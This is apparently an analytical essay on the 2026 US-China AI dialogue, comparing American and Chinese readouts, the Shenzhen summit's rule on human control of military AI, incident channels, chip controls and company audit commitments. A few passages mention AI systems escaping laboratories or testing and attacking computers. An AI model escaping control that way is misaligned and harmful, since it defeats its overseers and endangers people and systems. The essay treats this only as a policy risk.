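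Both governments published the result, and ChinaTechNews.com quotes the two versions, which match on almost everything except the name of the technology. The table compares them with what each side reported from Shenzhen two months later. Bessent's words come from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's come from Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

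| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
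| Human control, from Shenzhen | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

The September lines are close enough to count as joint endorsement. A commitment to hold talks and open a channel is also easy to check, because observers can see whether the officials meet. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the outcome a consensus between the two sides, and Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing welcomed it again two days later.

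A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the September trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent, who represents the Treasury, has been the main American voice on the subject. Trade officials can arrange a schedule and exchange testing methods, but they do not command missiles or drones, so a rule on military AI would eventually need the agreement of both defense establishments.

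The incident channel could be useful if an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other. The victim might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

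Earlier channels between Washington and Beijing give some reason for doubt. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. The line worked, but Beijing did not want to talk. An AI incident might be just as embarrassing for the government responsible, which would have to admit that a company on its territory had lost control of a model. If it kept quiet, the other government might never know that it should have been called.

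The agreement required very little of either side, and at least one of them wanted to keep it that way. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was more ambitious. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. He hoped the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

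By early December neither government appeared to have published a result from the November round. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, since the earlier round became public only when a Chinese spokesperson mentioned it. Even so, meeting by a certain month is about the easiest promise for two governments to keep and to show they have kept.

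### What they agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent described the rule in three ways in a single interview. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

These are three different rules. Suppose a commander orders an attack on an airfield and sends two hundred drones, which then pick their own targets. The attack satisfies the last version because a human launched it. It breaks the widest version because the drones decide whom to strike. It breaks the middle version if each strike counts as a major action, but not if only the whole attack does.

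The choice also determines how much the rule would restrict governments. The narrowest version would change almost nothing, because hardly any government would want software to start a war. The widest would forbid weapons that several armies are developing, and would probably go further than existing American policy. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every strike.

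Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the rule would work. It is also unclear whether China accepted the rule. As Xinhua reported it, Xi's remark about human control concerned AI in general and the need to guard against safety risks, and did not mention weapons or armed forces. The longer Chinese account of the meeting, Yang Yijun and Wang Pan's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same sentence about control and nothing about military use.

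Both Chinese accounts also present the sentence as what Xi said the two countries *should* do, separately from the two sides' agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship. By the definition used here, the Shenzhen rule is so far an American readout, not a joint endorsement.

Bessent's account may be accurate. Leaders often say more in a meeting than their governments publish, and Beijing does not appear to have contradicted him. Keeping AI under human control could easily include keeping it from starting a battle. Chinese officials may also have wanted to avoid publishing a sentence that Washington could quote the next time a Chinese company displayed an autonomous drone.

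But American accounts of what China has accepted should be read with caution, because one recent claim of agreement turned out to mean only that China did not object. In September, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this the same day, its spokesperson answered that China took the American position seriously and respected the American term, according to Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson then went on to speak of "artificial intelligence". In November, Yang and Wang used the Chinese for "super intelligence" where they reported Trump's hopes for cooperation, and the ordinary term for AI where they reported Xi's.

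A rule on nuclear launch would have fit better in the joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin published in Shenzhen the same afternoon. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration does not mention AI. A sentence requiring a human to decide on any launch would have added Russia to the four powers that already have this rule. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the three leaders proposed such a sentence.

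The declaration itself would do poorly on the five tests. It is a single agreed text, but it contains no timetable and no reductions. Putin conceded that it set no ambitious goals and added that nobody would be forced to comply (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

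Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, pointed to another part of the text, in which the three leaders declared that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction and that countries should respect the immunity of state officials. One of the three is wanted by the court. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Eyal told Renshaw and Hunnicutt. Large powers can thus use a joint endorsement to attack a norm that many smaller states have adopted. A government in Africa or Latin America that reads the Shenzhen texts together may wonder why it should follow these powers on AI.

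Sun Chenghao, from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is more hopeful and expects such dealings to set useful precedents. Bessent's statement might also have an unintended effect, because campaigners can now quote an American cabinet member saying that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes. Bower found this kind of gap between words and conduct useful in the landmine case, but here it exists only on the American side, because Beijing has published no similar statement.

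### What both governments did around the summits

The first test of the Shenzhen rule came in Geneva on the night after Bessent's interview, when the United States helped block the mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Like the nuclear vote, and for the same reasons, this does not strictly contradict what Bessent said. But the United States passed up an easy opportunity to support the principle in a forum where China was also present.

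The chip controls are harder to interpret. On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centers abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. The best chip that China may buy under license is still Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s. According to AsiaOne, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

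None of this breaks the September agreement, which contains no promise about chips, and it did not stop the summit. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the decades when Washington and Moscow negotiated arms treaties. Bessent made a similar argument when he said the rule on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

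He is probably right about a rule on military launch decisions, because neither side needs to trust the other about semiconductors to keep its own generals in charge. But he would be wrong about a limit on frontier training, because chips would determine which side was ahead when the limit took effect. Beijing had already objected to technology restrictions on 12 November, when spokesperson Mao Ning said that the United States should stop using spy stories as a pretext for them (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026).

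Inside the United States, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September, three days after the White House published the results of Xi's visit. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

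An audit is more demanding than anything in the joint texts, because a company has to take a definite step, hiring an outside auditor by 31 December, and the auditor may find something embarrassing. But a company that drops its commitment faces no penalty. The commitments also have no visible connection to the deal with China. The companies had their own reasons to act after the summer's escapes from testing, and the accord does not depend on Chinese developers doing the same.

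The accord could gain an international role if the dialogue works as Bessent hoped. American officials could show Chinese officials what the auditors check and ask whether Chinese developers would accept similar checks. Matching audit rules in both countries would pass most of the five tests. They would be specific and mildly costly, and outsiders could see whether companies complied. Other governments could copy them without buying chips or revealing anything about their armed forces.

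### The next meeting

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, so trade will limit the time for AI. Still, a Chinese statement that mentioned military use would turn the Shenzhen rule into a joint endorsement. A date for the next round of the dialogue, or a list of incidents that each side must report, would show that the September agreement had survived its first deadline.

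The G20 is also a convenient place to extend the rule on nuclear launch, since six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India) are members. Putin has said he will consider attending. If all six endorsed a single sentence on human control, it would cover states with more than nine-tenths of the world's warheads. It would not cover Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and at least one of them has a law that conflicts with that rule.
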